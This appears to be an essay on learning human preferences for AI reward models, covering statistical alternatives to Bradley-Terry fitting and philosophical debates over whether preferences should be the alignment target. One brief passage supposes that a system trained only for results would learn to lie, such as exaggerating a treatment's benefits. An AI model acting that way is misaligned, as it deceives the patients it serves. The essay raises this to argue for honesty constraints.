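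The ranges also helped to detect hidden context. In the bell-curve version, differences between answers accounted for 89% of the variation in scores with helpfulness data, 77% with harmlessness data, and only 53% with both together. The method is most useful when nobody has recorded which standard each rater used, because if a developer has that record, it is simpler to train two separate reward models.

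A cautious ranking still compares different people's scores, and comparisons don't determine where each person's zero is. In the Pell Grant example, mentioning the grant scores 1 unit lower than leaving it out for 80% of users and 10 units higher for the others. If leaving it out scores 0 for everyone, the worst result of mentioning it is −1, so a cautious ranking favors leaving it out. If mentioning it scores 0 for everyone, the worst result of leaving it out is −10, so a cautious ranking favors mentioning it. Each user's choice between the two answers is the same in both cases. The fitted ranges therefore depend on choices about other answers and on the model's assumptions, including that it draws the scores of the two answers independently.

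### Groups of raters and personal scores

Another method fits several reward models, each representing part of the population. One algorithm starts with a guess at how to group the raters, fits a Bradley-Terry model to each group, moves each rater to the group whose model best predicts their choices, and repeats. This method drops the assumption that everyone shares a single score, but it still assumes that people within a group differ only by noise. It also needs data that identifies each rater and includes several of their choices.

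*Pairwise-calibrated rewards*, proposed in 2025, can be learned without knowing who made each choice. The method learns a set of reward models such that, for every pair of answers A and B, the share of models that score A higher matches the share of raters who prefer A. This preserves a 60 to 40 split among raters, which a single reward model would reduce to a small gap between two scores. But calibration does not show which population the data came from. In the earlier example, two populations split evenly on every pair, although A was the compromise in one and B in the other. A set of reward models that represents either population would be perfectly calibrated for both.

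Personal scores are the extreme case of this approach. In PRISM-X, the most realistic test so far, they improved little on pooled ratings. But each person had supplied few ratings, and those were two years old, so the test does not rule out larger benefits from better data.

Separate scores work well for questions where each user can get a different answer. When everyone must get the same answer, the developer still needs a rule for combining the groups' scores, such as maximizing the average or helping the group that fares worst.

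### Following the majority to find the average

The *sign estimator* keeps one score and anonymous data, but drops the assumption that people differ only by noise. In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) want the score to rank answers by average utility. They show that ordinary fitting can fail to do this because, under simplifying assumptions about the data, it weights each person's tastes by how uncertain that person's choices are. Someone who picks their preferred answer 99% of the time on typical pairs gets about a 24th of the weight of someone who does so 60% of the time.

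Aouad and colleagues' alternative, the sign estimator, assumes that for every taste that departs from the average in one direction, an equally common taste departs just as far in the other. If so, the answer with the higher average utility also wins the majority vote. Training should then aim to put the majority's choice first in as many pairs as possible, without matching the size of each majority. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, a choice that contradicts the scores by one point adds 1.31 to the loss and one that contradicts them by ten points adds about 10, whereas the sign estimator counts each as one error. Since a count of errors gives training no slope to follow, they replace it with a smooth curve that they sharpen as training proceeds.

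The test used a simulated population because the true average utility had to be known. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each of 200 personas, based on real people's answers to about 500 survey questions, was to pick each answer in 43,834 pairs. These estimates were converted into a utility function for each persona, and the average of those functions served as the true average. With 200,000 simulated comparisons, ordinary fitting ordered about 13% of pairs differently from the true average, while the sign estimator did so for fewer than 8%. The angle between the learned weights and the true ones was 63 degrees with ordinary fitting and 41 degrees with the sign estimator, where 0 would be a perfect match and 90 would mean no relation.

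They also ran the grouping algorithm on this population, with five choices from each simulated user. Using two groups improved on ordinary fitting, but performance got worse with three or five. The sign estimator beat all of these versions without using information about which user made each choice. This is one of the few direct comparisons between two of the alternatives in this section, but one language model simulated all the raters, and they may disagree in simpler ways than people do.

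The symmetry assumption rules out some of the cases where pooled scores do worst. Suppose an answer is worth 1 point more than its rival to 70% of people and 10 points less to the other 30%, an average of 2.3 points less. People who follow the Bradley-Terry formula would still choose it 51% of the time, so both the sign estimator and ordinary fitting would rank it first. The Pell Grant example has the same structure. No method can correct the ranking in such a pair using only which answer each person chose.

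### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked raters how much they would pay for the better answer. Training minimizes the squared difference between the stated payment and the gap between the two answers' scores, instead of the Bradley-Terry loss. They collected more than 25,000 such judgements from five raters, who reported that naming an amount made each judgement take 6 to 10% longer.

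The payments contained information that the choices did not. A model trained on them predicted unseen payments with 56% less squared error than one trained on the choices with DPO. In the test where raters could also judge whole models, the two methods disagreed in 48 of 401 cases. The payment method selected a model that the rater liked at least as much as the alternative in 44 of these, and DPO did so in 16.

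The results were less impressive after ordinary training on the full dataset:

| Measure | DPO | Trained on payments |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with raters' choices | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, where one answer was better in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, where the difference was one of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

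Payments moved training away from style and toward the differences that raters valued most, as intended. But overall agreement was close to 50% for both methods, and below 50% for both on substantive differences, as classified by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The win rate against GPT-4 rose by more than half, from a very low base.

Willingness to pay depends on wealth. If a rich rater would pay $10 for a more formal tone and a poor one would pay $1 for a correct dosage, adding up dollars puts tone first. Whitfill and Slocum divide each rater's payments by that rater's standard deviation, which removes the effect of wealth if the rich rater pays ten times as much for everything. But this rescaling also gives a person who cares intensely about every answer no more influence than someone who hardly cares. And if one rater mostly saw differences in style while another saw medical errors, it would make a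 typical improvement in style count as much as a typical medical correction.

Whitfill and Slocum aim to represent the preferences of a single developer, using raters as stand-ins, so they don't claim to have solved the problem of combining different people's preferences. For their purpose, the raters' wealth is mainly a source of error. If a company used payments to decide what all its users should get, wealth would affect how much each person's preferences count.

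### Whether the gains can be compared

These results can't be used to rank the methods. The tests of score ranges, the sign estimator and payments all drew on Anthropic's dataset, but researchers judged score ranges by jailbreaks, the sign estimator by a simulated average, and payments by agreement with raters. The test of Nash learning used summaries instead.

Several of the tests also measured success by the same kind of choices whose reliability is in dispute. Nash learning aims for a higher win rate, so the summarization test can show that the method achieves its aim, but not that people are better off with the summaries. If the judge favors long answers, a method that fits the judge's choices more closely may only learn to write longer ones, as the results of Zhang and colleagues suggest. When the judge is a language model, its choices may also differ from what people want.

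The jailbreak test avoids this circularity because each pair had one answer already known to be harmful. The true average in the simulated population was also known, but only because the researchers had constructed it. In similar checks on people, researchers could measure whether an answer led to a correct decision, or ask users about it again after they had acted on it.

### When the rater had no preference

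None of these methods can recover a preference that raters don't have, but some might limit the errors caused by raters who choose at random. Such raters shrink a majority but don't reverse it, so Nash learning and the sign estimator still find the right winner, given enough data. Pairwise-calibrated rewards would misrepresent these raters as supporters of one answer or the other. Random choices might also widen a range of scores, which a cautious developer could mistake for serious disagreement.

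Indifferent raters do more harm when their choices lean in one direction. In the earlier example, 30% of raters firmly prefer A, and the rest have no view but pick the longer answer, B, 80% of the time. Nash learning, maximal lotteries and the sign estimator all put B first, as a Bradley-Terry model does. Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend shuffling the order of the answers so that position doesn't sway indifferent raters, but shuffling doesn't stop length from swaying them.

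Payments could help because a rater can say that the difference is worth nothing. If A's supporters would each pay $1 and the raters without a view honestly answer zero, A comes out ahead. B would overtake A only if the raters without a view named more than 71 cents on average. But Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiments suggest that people can construct prices on the spot too. The correction for wealth could also undo some of this protection, because dividing by each rater's standard deviation would magnify the amounts of someone who names a few cents for everything.

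Asking raters the same questions twice, and collecting both choices and payments each time, would show whether the payments are smaller where the choices are unstable. Maura-Rivero and colleagues list the underlying problem among the limitations of their approach. They ask what it means to prefer one answer to another, and whether showing people pairs of sentences is a realistic way to learn which they prefer.

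## Arguments over whether preferences are the right thing to learn

Even a perfect record of what people prefer would not show that an AI system should satisfy those preferences. A gambler might always pick the answer that helps him place another bet, whatever the wording, and a developer could still object to training on his choices. An economist might instead believe that an assistant should give people what they prefer, but that comparing two texts on a screen is a poor way to find that out. The evidence on stability and context-independence mostly concerns whether comparisons measure preferences. Experiments alone cannot settle the older dispute over whether an AI system should aim to satisfy them.

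### The case for preferences

According to the *preference-satisfaction theory of welfare*, a person's life goes better the more she gets what she prefers. *The Econ within or the Econ above* describes this as still the dominant criterion economists use to judge welfare, for instance in cost-benefit analysis.

Supporters of learning people's preferences see it as a form of respect. If Ann likes short answers and a developer believes that long ones would do her more good, the developer should defer to Ann, because she knows her own life better and has to live it. The developer also doesn't have to decide what a good life consists of. One user may care most about piety and another about pleasure, and an assistant can help both without ranking the two.

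Choices are also easier to observe than welfare. Bernheim argues that measuring well-being directly raises serious conceptual difficulties. Like choices, people's answers about how happy they are depend on context. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, point out that people's reports of their overall satisfaction depend on which part of their lives they are thinking about.

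People sometimes prefer things only because they are misinformed. In 1977 John Harsanyi proposed counting only the preferences a person would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. Suppose a patient prefers an answer that recommends ibuprofen to one that warns against it, because she doesn't know that ibuprofen is risky with her blood thinner. Her *informed preference* is for the answer that warns her.

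Relying on a person's informed preferences still respects her judgement, since the standard is what she herself would want if she were informed. But nobody can observe an informed preference, so someone has to work out what she would choose. Harsanyi also excluded antisocial preferences, such as those based on envy or malice. That exclusion is harder to reconcile with avoiding a theory of the good, because a malicious person may have all his facts right.

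Another defence, aimed at the mathematical objections, is that a model can predict choices even when no score can represent the preferences behind them. A pairwise preference model can already learn cycles, and one that also received the wording of the question and the order of the answers could learn framing effects. Learning these patterns takes more data. Ten answers need only ten scores, but they form 45 pairs, and there are 180 cases to learn if each pair can appear in both orders and under two wordings.

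Defenders can add that a system that had learned people's choices, biases included, would be much safer than one with unrelated goals, and would leave people time to work out what they really value. I think this answers the claim that inconsistent choices make preference learning impossible. But if the model correctly predicts that a rater will pick A under one wording and B under another, the developer still has to decide which answer the assistant should give.

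### Commitment and deprivation

In *Rational Fools* (1977), Amartya Sen objected that economists use a single ranking to represent what a person chooses, what benefits her and what she thinks she ought to do. He distinguished *sympathy* from *commitment*. If you try to stop torture because hearing about it makes you feel ill, you are acting from sympathy, and your own welfare is involved. If hearing about it doesn't make you any worse off but you try to stop the torture because you think it is wrong, you are acting from commitment.

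Sen illustrated the difference between what people choose and what is better for them with a story about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy lets the second choose, and the second takes the large apple. When the first complains, the second asks which he would have taken. "The small one," the first boy says, and the second replies that he has nothing to complain about, since he got it. But the first boy's anger suggests that he would have taken the small apple out of fairness, even though the large one was better for him.

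Raters can also choose out of commitment to what they think is right. A rater may pick the answer that tells a user to own up to a mistake, even though she would rather read an excuse if the mistake were hers. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of enjoyment without such a judgment. Most users might say they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, but this doesn't show they think it should write them, all things considered. A reward model receives the same kind of label in both cases.

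A different objection is that preferences adapt to what is available. Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum argued that, as a result, people in severe deprivation may stop wanting what they have no hope of getting. Sen cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which 48.5% of widowers but only 2.5% of widows described their health as poor or indifferent. He took this as a sign that the widows had come to expect little, not that they were healthier. The survey recorded opinions about health rather than preferences, but someone who doesn't regard herself as ill is unlikely to ask for treatment.

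Harsanyi's restriction doesn't solve this problem, because a person with *adaptive preferences* may know all the facts. A user who is used to dismissive doctors might rate a dismissive answer well, and training on such ratings would make dismissive answers more common. But correcting for adaptation requires someone to decide which modest wishes come from deprivation. A monk and a prisoner may both want very little, and no one could tell from their ratings alone which of them would have chosen that life.

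### Preferences as evidence

A defender could reply to Sen by counting commitments as preferences. The philosopher Daniel Hausman defines a preference this broadly, as a ranking that takes account of everything the person considers relevant. On this definition the first boy does prefer the small apple. But then satisfying a preference needn't benefit the person who has it, and Hausman concludes that welfare does not consist of satisfying preferences, even informed and rational ones.

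He still thinks preferences are usually good evidence about welfare, because people mostly choose what they reasonably believe will benefit them. Infante and colleagues report that he considers this evidence unreliable when people have false beliefs, knowingly act against their own interests, or have their choices distorted by something like inertia or conformity.

This view poses a problem for RLHF because many raters judge answers to other people's questions. A contractor who ranks answers about a stranger's divorce has no personal stake in them. Her choice is evidence of what would help the stranger only to the extent that she understands the stranger's situation. Arena's voters judge answers to their own questions, which avoids this problem, but they usually vote before finding out whether the answer was right.

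If preferences are only evidence, other evidence can outweigh them. A developer who learns that people regretted following highly rated advice could give the rating less weight without claiming that they had misreported what they liked.

### Which choices count when choices conflict

*Behavioral welfare economics* studies which choices to use in judging people's welfare when context affects what they choose. One approach, which Hausman named *preference purification*, treats inconsistent choices as mistakes and tries to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without those mistakes. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who argue for policies that nudge people toward better choices, describe the reconstructed choice as the one people would make with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

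Some mistakes are easy to identify. If two companies sell the same electricity and a customer picks the more expensive one, it is safe to assume she would rather pay less. The mistake is harder to identify in an experiment that Infante and colleagues discuss. Students who chose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while those who had been given the mug and could sell it wanted a median of $7.12. The difference seems irrational, but it doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low. Similarly, a rater who prefers an answer with an arithmetic error has probably made a mistake, but it is less clear whether a rater who prefers a formal answer before lunch and a friendly one after it has made one.

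Infante and colleagues argue that purification assumes an *inner rational agent*, a perfectly consistent chooser inside a shell of human psychology. They imagine Joe, who takes whichever of cream cake and fruit a cafeteria displays more prominently, and SuperReasoner, who is Joe without any limits on attention, information, cognitive ability or self-control. SuperReasoner may know everything about the cake's taste and its effect on his health, yet still be unable to work out how to weigh one against the other. Hausman himself accepts that sound reasoning may fail to rank some options. If it fails to rank the cake and the fruit, a choice that depends on the display need not be an error.

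*On the Econ within* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016), a reply to comments from Hausman, acknowledges that he doesn't fully endorse the approach it criticizes. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification without assuming an inner agent. It appeals to *structural rationality*, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together rather than how she reasons. This makes the idea less mysterious, but coherence alone doesn't settle the value of the mug, because a student could become consistent by valuing it at $3.12, $7.12 or anything in between.

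Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to do without hidden preferences. They hold that choices deserve respect because they are choices, whether or not they reflect something deeper. A person *unambiguously chooses* one option over another if she never, in any condition that counts, picks the second when the first is available. If her choices conflict, the two options remain unranked.

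### One rater, two wordings

Suppose that Ann compares three answers about a rash. A is thorough but alarming, B is plain, and C is wrong. Some tasks ask which answer to keep and others ask which to discard:

| Answers shown | Asked which to keep | Asked which to discard |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Keeps A | Discards A, leaving B |
| A and C | Keeps A | Discards C, leaving A |
| B and C | Keeps B | Discards C, leaving B |

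Perhaps the word "keep" makes her look for strengths and "discard" makes her look for faults, and A has more of both. By Bernheim and Rangel's criterion, A and B are each better for her than C, but neither is better than the other. If 80% of the tasks used "keep", a Bradley-Terry model would put A 1.4 points ahead of B. Bernheim and Rangel's criterion would give the same result however often each word appeared.

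They treat wording as an *ancillary condition*, a feature of the act of choosing rather than of the options. To tell the two apart, they suggest asking what would change if someone else chose on the person's behalf. A car stays red whoever picks it, so color is a feature of the option. But the wording of the question Ann answered is not part of the text an assistant later shows her.

A developer might argue that the second wording confuses people and discard the choices made under it, so that A would win. Bernheim and Rangel allow this but want an explicit justification, which they stress can't come from the pattern of choices alone.

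Bernheim and Rangel's criterion is hard to apply to ordinary preference data. It ranks A above C only if Ann never picks C over A, but people make mistakes. If she mistakenly picks C 5% of the time, she has only a 0.6% chance of getting through 100 comparisons without a mistake, and a single one leaves A and C unranked. Most datasets also contain only pairs, whereas the proof that the criterion never produces a cycle requires larger menus. If Ann unambiguously chose A over B, B over C and C over A, any choice from all three would contradict one of those rankings. Data from pairs alone don't include that choice, so the criterion can produce a cycle.

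Infante and colleagues would question whether Ann has any underlying preference between A and B. One could test this by showing her both of her choices and asking her to reconcile them, as Lichtenstein and Slovic did with students who had reversed their preferences between bets. If Ann settles on A whichever wording she saw last, someone who believes in purification can cite that consistency as evidence. If she settles on whichever answer the latest wording favors, there is no consistent preference to recover. Even a consistent answer could reflect a preference she formed during the conversation.

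Neither side's argument justifies training the assistant to prefer A. The assistant could offer Ann both answers, or ask whether she wants the details. If it has to give everyone the same answer, the developer needs a standard other than Ann's choices, such as whether people who read A are more likely to see a doctor when they should.

### The attack on preferences in AI alignment

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and finds that most don't define values and use preferences as a stand-in. The review probably overstates how common this is in the field. Its sample was selected from papers citing four influential earlier ones, including those by Christiano and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues, so work on learning from human feedback was likely to dominate. It also covers only papers published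 up to 2024.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the underlying view *preferentist* and divide it into four theses. Someone can accept one without the others.

| Thesis | Main objection |
|---|---|
| People act roughly as if maximizing a utility function that represents their preferences | People construct preferences from reasons and values, and sometimes cannot compare their options |
| Rational agents maximize expected utility, and researchers should design and analyze AI systems by this standard | Rationality doesn't require it, and it doesn't tell anyone which preferences are acceptable |
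| An AI system aligned with one person satisfies her preferences | Her preferences change, conflict across situations and may be harmful |
| An AI system aligned with many people satisfies their combined preferences | The preferences that developers collect may not track welfare, and combining them requires contested comparisons between people |

They give the example of someone deciding whether to leave a democracy where she risks poverty for a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may be unable to compare the two, which is different from being indifferent. If she were indifferent, a small pay rise in either country would settle the matter, but it might not. Giving each option a single score cannot represent this, because equal scores would mean she is indifferent and different scores would mean she prefers one.

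They accept that a score can work for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people are willing to trade quality against cost. For general assistants, they propose to replace preferences with the norms of a social role, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. They suggest that a good assistant admits uncertainty about what the user wants and helps her think through a hard choice without claiming to know the best option. It also gives her lasting values priority over a passing request, and may refuse to help her harm others.

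On their account, developers already do something like this. When OpenAI asked contractors which answer was more helpful or truthful, the contractors were judging how well each answer met a standard, as one might judge whether a knife is a good knife. Their choices were evidence about the standard, not the target of learning. This resembles Hausman's view, except that the choices are evidence about norms rather than welfare.

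Judging answers against norms instead of preferences leaves the problems of measurement in place. Someone still has to judge whether an answer "respects the user's autonomy", and length or order can sway that judgement as easily as a judgement of which answer is better. But a norm gives other people something to check the judgement against. If a rater says that an answer respects autonomy when it conceals one of the user's options, another person can point out the mistake, which they could not do if the rater had only stated a preference.

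### Richer accounts of value

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, propose *thick models of value*, which represent what people care about, why they care about it and how their values support one another. If a user asks for help with her health, her past choices may suggest that she wants to live as long as possible, while a conversation might establish that she wants energy and enjoyment. Edelman and colleagues argue that attempts to clean up preferences already depend on this kind of understanding. Harsanyi's method requires some idea of which facts are relevant, and Bernheim and Rangel's requires knowing which conditions are ancillary. Neither can be learned from preferences.

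To find such values, a developer would have to ask people for reasons as well as choices. Checking the result is harder. Edelman and colleagues want to separate real values from fads and addictions partly by whether most people would recognize them as values, which could exclude an unusual value. They want to separate real growth from manipulation by what a person would endorse on reflection, a test that resembles Harsanyi's informed preferences. They say the approach is still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

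*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) takes fair agreement as the ideal. Because negotiating every decision would take too much time and effort, it recommends approximations that give up some accuracy to save both. An assistant might follow an established rule in a routine case and simulate a negotiation in an unusual one. But measuring an approximation's error requires cases where the fair agreement is known. Without such cases, a simulated negotiation could be consistent and efficient yet favor one party without anyone noticing.

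Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, reject both combined preferences and negotiation as the foundation. They want a fixed floor, with competence as the goal and accuracy, honesty and lawfulness as limits on how a system may pursue it. Above the floor, systems could adapt to different users and cultures. Of these proposals, theirs has the most concrete checks:

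| Part of the floor | Proposed check |
|---|---|
| Competence | Results chosen in advance, such as patients' health or whether a business survives |
| Accuracy | Forecasting scores, and whether claims made with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time |
| Honesty | Whether the confidence a model expresses matches its internal probabilities, however someone phrases the question |
| Lawfulness | Measures of how predictably and impartially institutions apply rules |

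Some proposals treat honesty as a constraint rather than as one goal among several, because a system trained only for good results would learn to lie when lying improves them. For example, it might exaggerate a treatment's benefits to persuade more patients to complete it.

The checks for accuracy and honesty don't depend on raters' approval, an advantage where raters reward flattery. The check for lawfulness is weaker because it measures a country's institutions rather than an assistant's answer. Kazeev and Phan also acknowledge that measuring competence requires choosing which result matters. A recommendation about education could aim at higher earnings or greater independence, and they leave that choice to the user. Preferences therefore still set the goal for much of what an assistant does.

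It is also unclear what gives the floor its authority. Kazeev and Phan defend it as what people want from AI on reflection, which is again close to an appeal to informed preferences. *Against Coercion* (2026), which proposes treating alignment as a social contract, objects that there is no list of values everyone would accept, and that ethical theories differ on what belongs on one. A short floor may attract wider agreement than a complete list, but someone still has to decide how strictly to apply it. Kazeev and Phan would let an assistant write a persuasive sales pitch but not invent a customer's testimonial, and some people would draw the line elsewhere.

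### Whether agreement avoids aggregation

An assistant with bad medical news for a user could state it at once, ask first how much she wants to know, or refer her to a doctor. If three groups had to choose one of these as a norm, their rankings could form a Condorcet cycle as easily as rankings of three answers could. Arrow's theorem applies to any rule that combines people's rankings of norms into a group ranking. Requiring unanimity avoids a cycle only by leaving some norms unranked, and it lets anyone who benefits from the present arrangement block a change.

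Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that people don't need to agree where one person's assistant hardly affects anyone else, because each can use a different system. They argue that when agreement is necessary, norms should be easier to settle than a ranking of all possible outcomes. If actual negotiation fails or takes too many resources, they say, developers can ask what people would have agreed to under fair conditions.

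The reply about separate systems is the strongest because such systems remove the need for a common decision in many cases. Relying on hypothetical agreement still has a difficulty. To predict a bargain, a developer has to specify what each party could insist on and what happens if talks fail, and these assumptions can determine the outcome much as the weights do in Harsanyi's sum of utilities. Kazeev and Phan also object that people with harmful values may agree on a harmful norm even through a fair procedure.

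Some versions of contractualism do change how people's interests combine. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon asks whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle, which means comparing individual objections instead of adding them up. Suppose a safety warning slightly annoys 1,000 users, harming each by 1 unit, and saves another user from a harm of 500 units. Adding up utilities favors removing the warning, by 1,000 to 500. Comparing the strongest objection on each side favors keeping it, by 500 to 1. This protects a small minority with a lot at stake, like the low-income students who need to hear about the Pell Grant. But it still requires someone to compare one person's annoyance with another's harm, which is the kind of comparison Robbins said nobody could test.

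Norms reduce the amount of information developers need, because one norm can cover thousands of prompts. A whole population could consider a few dozen norms, but it could not compare every pair of answers. However, people who accept the same wording may apply it differently. In PRISM-X, people's general statements were a poor guide to which conversations they preferred. If everyone accepts "be honest but kind" and raters then split 60 to 40 over which answer is both, the developer again needs a rule for combining their judgements.
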